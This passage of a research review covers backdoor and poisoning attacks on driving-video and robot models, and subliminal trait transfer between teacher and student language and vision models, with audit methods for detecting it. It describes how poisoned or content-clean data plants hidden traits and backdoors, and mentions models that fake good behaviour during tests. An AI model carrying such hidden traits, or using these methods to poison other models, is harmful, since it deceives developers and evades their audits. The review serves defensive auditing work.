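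In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) made a subtler change to driving video. They added a delivery rider in yellow to the first four frames of some eight-frame clips and left the last four unaltered, so the rider vanished halfway through. With 5% of the clips poisoned, the trained model predicted a road without the rider in 92.5% of tests where the rider appeared in all four input frames, compared with 18.8% for a model trained on clean clips. When some of the input frames lacked the rider, the attack succeeded in 78.4% of tests, which suggests that the model had learned from the sequence as well as from single frames.

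Shuai and colleagues did not test a detector. Each frame might pass as an ordinary street scene, because the fault is in the change from the fourth frame to the fifth. An auditor could use object-tracking software to flag riders who disappear, although real riders also leave the picture or pass behind vehicles.

Robots can learn from far fewer clips, so a handful of poisoned clips makes up a larger share of the training data. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) replaced five of 500 demonstrations, and *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) added one or three poisoned episodes to 320 clean ones. The added episodes repeat their first observation throughout, so a check for frozen video should find them. The trigger in *State Backdoor* (2026) is harder to spot because it is the robot arm's starting position, which is a normal part of any demonstration.

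Two defences for robots work during use and do not clean the training data. *TMT* (2026) describes a detector that monitors a robot's control model. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) describes a defence that checks camera images for suspicious objects outside the work area and removes those objects before the images reach the model.

Synthetic video can also be compromised when the source recordings look clean. In *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026) slightly perturbed robot recordings that showed only safe behaviour. When a developer used a world model to generate more training video from these recordings, it could produce dangerous demonstrations, even from a harmless prompt. The attack worked better with vague prompts and unfamiliar scenes. It assumes full access to the world model, which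 is realistic when the developer uses a public one.

An auditor therefore has to check the generated clips as well as the recordings behind them. A viewer may easily spot dangerous movements in the clips, but a developer who generates thousands of hours of video can't watch it all. None of these studies, from 2020 to 2026, ran a detector on synthetic video before training a model on it.

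## Traits carried by data that passes content checks

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from output unrelated to that trait. The effect requires no trigger, mark or false label. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named it in *Subliminal Learning*.

### Owls, numbers and handwritten digits

Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that wasn't a plain list, then fine-tuned the original model on the rest. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned model named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Harmful behaviour passed on in the same way, even after Cloud's team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The team could not reliably detect the traits in the data by asking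 language models to classify it, showing a model many examples at once, or reading examples themselves.

The transfer of traits depended on the teacher and student sharing a starting model. Training on numbers generated by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not students based on Qwen2.5. Traits also passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version.

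Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Besides its outputs for the digits, the network has extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits, which changes its inner layers. A student with the same starting weights then learns to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. Afterwards the student can classify handwritten digits, although its training included no digit images or labels. With enough noise images, a single extra output gave about 83% accuracy.

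In this small network, the two models didn't have to start out identical for some of the ability to transfer. Brockers and colleagues gave the student new random inner layers, or even a different design, and transfer still occurred if the output layers matched and there were enough extra outputs. When they randomised the layer that classifies the digits, accuracy fell to chance. Models that different companies train from scratch are unlikely to have matching output layers, which is consistent with the failure of traits to transfer between GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5.

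### Number labels that change a preference for pictures

Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether the effect occurs when the training data includes images. They used four vision-language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each target animal, such as a panda, the experiment had five steps:

1. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on 2,000 pairs of pictures to always choose the panda. A control copy trained on the same pairs but chose the panda half the time.
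2. Both teachers received the same images of one to eight coloured shapes. They had to count the shapes and write eight two-digit numbers from a range that depended on the count.
3. The team kept an image only if both teachers had counted correctly and written valid numbers. From 20,480 images, they selected 8,000.
4. They fine-tuned two fresh copies of the original model on these images, one with each teacher's numbers as labels.
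5. They showed each student 1,200 sets of six animal pictures and asked questions such as which picture it would keep.

For an image with four shapes, the numbers had to be between 25 and 49. In one case the biased teacher wrote 34 38 40 42 44 47 49 32 and the control teacher wrote 34 48 25 42 27 33 45 32. Both answers are correct. In an experiment where the biased teacher preferred lions, the two teachers wrote the same number in the same position 69% of the time, and each number was about equally common in both sets. A statistical test on tens of thousands of numbers might still tell the sets apart, but it would not show that one teacher preferred lions.

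The number labels, not the pixels, carried the trait in this experiment. Both students were trained on identical images made by a simple drawing program, and only the labels came from a vision-language model.

The largest shift, 9.92 percentage points, was for pandas in the model with 3 billion parameters. The student of the biased teacher chose the panda 40.42% of the time, compared with 30.50% for the control student. The shift varied with the animal, the model and the way the teacher picked its numbers, as the table shows.

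| Model size and animal | Shift when the teacher wrote its likeliest numbers | Shift when it drew numbers at random from its predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, panda | 9.92 points | 1.58 points |
| 3 billion, lion | 5.67 points | 5.33 points |
| 7 billion, dolphin | 3.25 points | 6.00 points |

The students acquired only a small part of the preference. In Hatami and colleagues' tests of the 3-billion-parameter model, biased teachers chose their animal 81 to 88 points more often than control teachers did, and the largest student shift was about an eighth of that. The students still recognised the animals almost perfectly when asked to find one by name.

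The 9.92 figure is also the highest result from 48 combinations of model, animal and method, so a typical shift is smaller. The confidence intervals seem to cover variation between test questions but not between training runs. In a side experiment that trained only the first language layer, the panda student chose pandas 2.58 points less often than its control, and the confidence interval excluded zero. Differences of two or three points between single training runs are therefore weak evidence of transfer.

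The panda shift grew with each increase in dataset size, from 3.17 points with 512 examples to 9.92 points with 8,000. Larger sets also meant more training steps, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two. With three other combinations of model and animal, the shift didn't rise steadily.

Hatami and colleagues also tested preferences for facial features, such as beards and hats. In the smallest model, the shifts were between 1.33 and 3.50 points, and some of the intervals included zero. Another test compared the models' explanations of their choices, with animal names removed. Of the 334 cases where the biased teacher and both students had picked the same image, the biased student's wording was closer to the teacher's in 168, and the control student's was closer in 71. Training on the numbers had therefore changed more than the preference the team intended to transfer.

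### Why unrelated data moves a student toward its teacher

A network's weights can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. The student begins at the original model's position. The biased teacher is a distance ε away in the direction d, where d has length 1. If training moves the student by u, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

‖u‖² − 2ε(u · d).

The student gets closer to the teacher if this is negative, which happens when u points partly toward the teacher and the step is small enough. Suppose there are two weights, ε is 1, d is (1, 0) and u is (0.1, 0.3). The squared distance changes by 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10, so the student has moved closer even though most of its movement was sideways.

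The teacher's numbers differ from the original model's because its weights have moved along d. A student that starts from the same weights and is trained to reproduce those numbers tends to make part of the same change. Moving along d also raised the teacher's preference for pandas, so it raises the student's too. Cloud and colleagues proved that one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student toward the teacher. The proof doesn't guarantee that thousands of later steps will keep doing so, which may be why more data didn't always strengthen the effect.

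This argument doesn't require the numbers to have a meaningful connection with pandas. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether such a connection exists in language models. A teacher that prefers cats might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. If such associations carried the trait, adding random noise to the weights should weaken the effect. They added the same noise to the teacher and the student before the experiment, and the shift in preference became 1.9 times as large in one model and 1.3 times as large in another. They conclude that accidental connections in the weights, shared by teacher and student, play a key role, though they tried only one version of the test. If they are right, even a more careful check of the data's content would not find the trait.

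### Pixels, speech and video

Searches of arXiv and the web found no experiment in which a trait passed through generated images or speech themselves. The searches didn't specifically cover video, and none of the studies they returned tested it.

The proof by Cloud and colleagues doesn't depend on the type of data, so traits could plausibly pass through generated media to a student that starts from the same weights as the generator. How much would pass is unknown. Someone who receives generated pictures has only the finished output, which contains less information than the generator's probabilities for every possible output. In one language-model experiment in *Beyond Owls* (2026), a learned numerical skill passed to students that trained on the teacher's probabilities but not to those that trained on its finished text. Preferences do pass through generated sequences of numbers, so this result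 doesn't settle the question for pictures.

Researchers could test this directly by fine-tuning one copy of an image generator to favour pandas and using it to make pictures of kitchens. They would then remove any picture containing an animal, train a fresh copy of the generator on the rest, and count the pandas it produces when prompted for "an animal". For comparison, a control generator without the panda preference would have to make pictures of the same kitchens.

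Training on lists of numbers can change how a model represents images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith and colleagues trained student models on numbers from a teacher, a vision-language model told to love an animal, colour, pattern, art style or object. In 53 of 56 students, the features for unrelated pictures, such as clouds, shifted toward those for pictures showing the teacher's trait. For the 30 animal and colour students, the average shift was 5.44% of the distance between the features for pictures of other things and those for pictures of the trait. Students of a teacher with no assigned trait showed almost no shift.

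Some traits then reached generated pictures. The diffusion model Qwen-Image encodes its prompts with the same vision-language model, so the team could replace that model with a student. With a cat student, the prompt "My favorite cute creature." produced cats 8.9 percentage points more often. Colours and art styles hardly changed. The student's training data contained no pictures, so an audit of the image generator's training pictures would have missed the cause. The developer would also have to check what the text encoder was trained on.

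### Records of the source and tests of the teacher

An auditor who can't find a trait in the data can examine the model that generated the data and a model trained on it. These checks differ in what they require and in whether they can be done before the main training run.

| Check | What it needs | Before the main training run? |
|---|---|---|
| Recording which model made the data | Reliable records from the supplier | Yes |
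| Testing the teacher | Access to the teacher as the supplier used it | Yes |
| Comparing gradients with known traits | The student's starting weights and a list of possible traits | Yes |
| Examining a trial student | At least one extra training run | Yes, at the cost of that run |

Recording the teacher's base model takes little effort, and the findings of Cloud and colleagues give a direct reason to do it. If the teacher and the intended student share a base model, the developer can have a different model label the images. But product names don't always reveal a shared origin, as with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Using a different base model isn't a complete defence either. Gisler and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different base models through ordinary prose. That prose still contained some meaningful associations with the trait, which a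 content check could have detected.

Gisler and colleagues suggest keeping records and testing the teacher model, but they didn't try either measure. Their experiment shows why checking accuracy isn't enough. They told a model to love dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, then kept only the paraphrases that another model judged faithful. Student models trained on these paraphrases named dolphins as their favourite animal 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The shift was 18.1 points even when the sentences insulted dolphins. It was 11.1 points for eagles, and the result for owls was compatible with chance. An image caption can likewise be accurate and still come from a biased model, though the experiment didn't include captions.

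To test the teacher, an auditor needs to know how the supplier used it. In many of these experiments the trait came from a system prompt, a standing instruction that the data doesn't include. An auditor who tested the same model without that instruction would not find the trait. The supplier's records should therefore include the full instructions as well as the model's name.

The teacher's behaviour can also be a poor guide to the student's. Amjith and colleagues told one teacher to hate cats, and its students named cats as an animal they love in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a teacher that loves cats and 8% for the original model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often move toward traits similar to the teacher's, sometimes more than toward the teacher's own. A test for emerald as a favourite colour could miss a student that had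 shifted to another green. *Beyond Owls* reports that backdoors can also pass to students, and a test without the trigger wouldn't reveal one. Cloud and colleagues add that a model that fakes good behaviour during tests may hide a harmful trait.

### Gradients on the untrained student

In a paper at a workshop of the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Hadley and Gultepe looked for the trait in how the data would change the student model. The auditor runs the suspect examples through the student's starting model, without training it, and calculates the gradient, which shows how the model's internal activity would have to change to predict those examples better. The auditor then averages the gradients and measures how closely the average lines up with known directions for possible traits, such as "cat" or "owl".

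Hadley and Gultepe obtained these directions by asking the model about 55 animals and comparing its internal activity for each one with the average. They steered some teachers by adding one of these directions to the model's activity while it wrote numbers. On data from steered teachers, the average gradient aligned with the direction for the correct animal, clearly in Gemma 2B and less clearly in Llama 3.1 8B. The model's activity while reading the same data showed no such alignment.

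The gradients gave no useful information in either model when the data came from teachers that had received a system prompt instead. Hadley and Gultepe also say they probably would not have identified the hidden traits without having the correct directions in advance. The method is therefore a way to test for a short list of suspected traits, and so far it has worked only for one artificial kind of teacher.

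Researchers disagree somewhat about how general that failure is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that prompted teachers also pass on their traits mainly through a single steering direction, and that prompts no such direction can imitate don't transfer. Hadley and Gultepe tried to learn such a direction from prompted data and failed. The two papers used different set-ups, so an auditor should test the gradient check on the intended model, with teachers whose traits are known, before trusting a negative result.

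*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) searches for a human-readable prompt that recovers the teacher's trait from the training data, and tests prompts on the initial model. This method doesn't need a list of directions. Like the gradient check, it has been used on lists of numbers, not on labelled images.

### Examining a trial student

The most direct check is to train a student on part of the data and compare it with a control, but a small trial may miss the effect. In the panda experiment, 512 examples gave a shift of 3.17 points, while the uncertainty in the full experiment was about ±2 points from the choice of test questions alone. The auditor also has to guess which preferences to ask about.

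The weight lens, which Amjith and colleagues developed, avoids that guess by examining the trained student's weights. For each word w in a list, the auditor finds a direction τ that represents the word in the original model. If ΔWₘ is the change that training made to the m-th weight matrix, the word's score is

s(w) = Σ ‖τᵀΔWₘ‖².

A high score means training changed the weights strongly in the direction of that word. The auditor needs the weights before and after training but not the data. Among 12,688 English words, the trait ranked first for 24 of the 30 animal and colour students and in the top ten for all of them. When another word ranked first, it was usually closely related to the trait, such as "kitten" for cat students.

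The lens always ranks some word first, even for a student with no hidden trait, so the team trained ten students on a neutral teacher's numbers as a baseline. Comparing other students' scores with the baseline separated students with a trait from those without one almost perfectly. The lens did worse when the teacher's trait was hatred of something. For 19 students of such teachers, the top words were negative ones such as "coward", and the hated thing never reached the top ten. A trait that no word or short phrase describes could be even harder to identify.

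Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, use several trial students and need no word list. Their method, STIFLE, assumes that a teacher's trait changes every student in much the same way, while useful skills vary with the task. The auditor has the teacher make several datasets, trains one student on each, and calculates

S⁻¹Δ̄,

where Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S describes how much the changes vary between students. If the different kinds of change vary independently, this divides each average by its variance. Suppose four datasets move the students by 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 along the trait's direction, and by 2, 4, 6 and 8 along a skill's direction. The trait has an average of 1 and a variance of 0.005, which gives 200. The skill has an average of 5 and a variance of 5, which gives 1. The small but consistent change now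 dominates.

To find out what the resulting direction means, the auditor exaggerates it in a student model and reads the model's answers. Egan and colleagues found that the exaggerated models mentioned the hidden animal even when asked unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. In the tests they report, removing the right amount of the same direction eliminated the preference without harming the task. But STIFLE returns a direction even when there is no trait, and the team tested only animal preferences in one language model. The auditor also needs either access to the teacher model to generate more data, or a supplier who has already delivered several different datasets from it.

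A trial may not predict the result of the main training run if the two use different training methods. These trial students mostly used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Amjith and colleagues report that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found transfer in language models to be strongest with a medium number of added weights and absent when training changes all the weights. In their own image experiments, transfer was stronger with full training. On the prompt "My favorite animal.", cat students raised the share of cat pictures by 9.9 points after LoRA training and by 21.4 points after full training. An auditor who plans a full training run should therefore use full training for at least one trial student.
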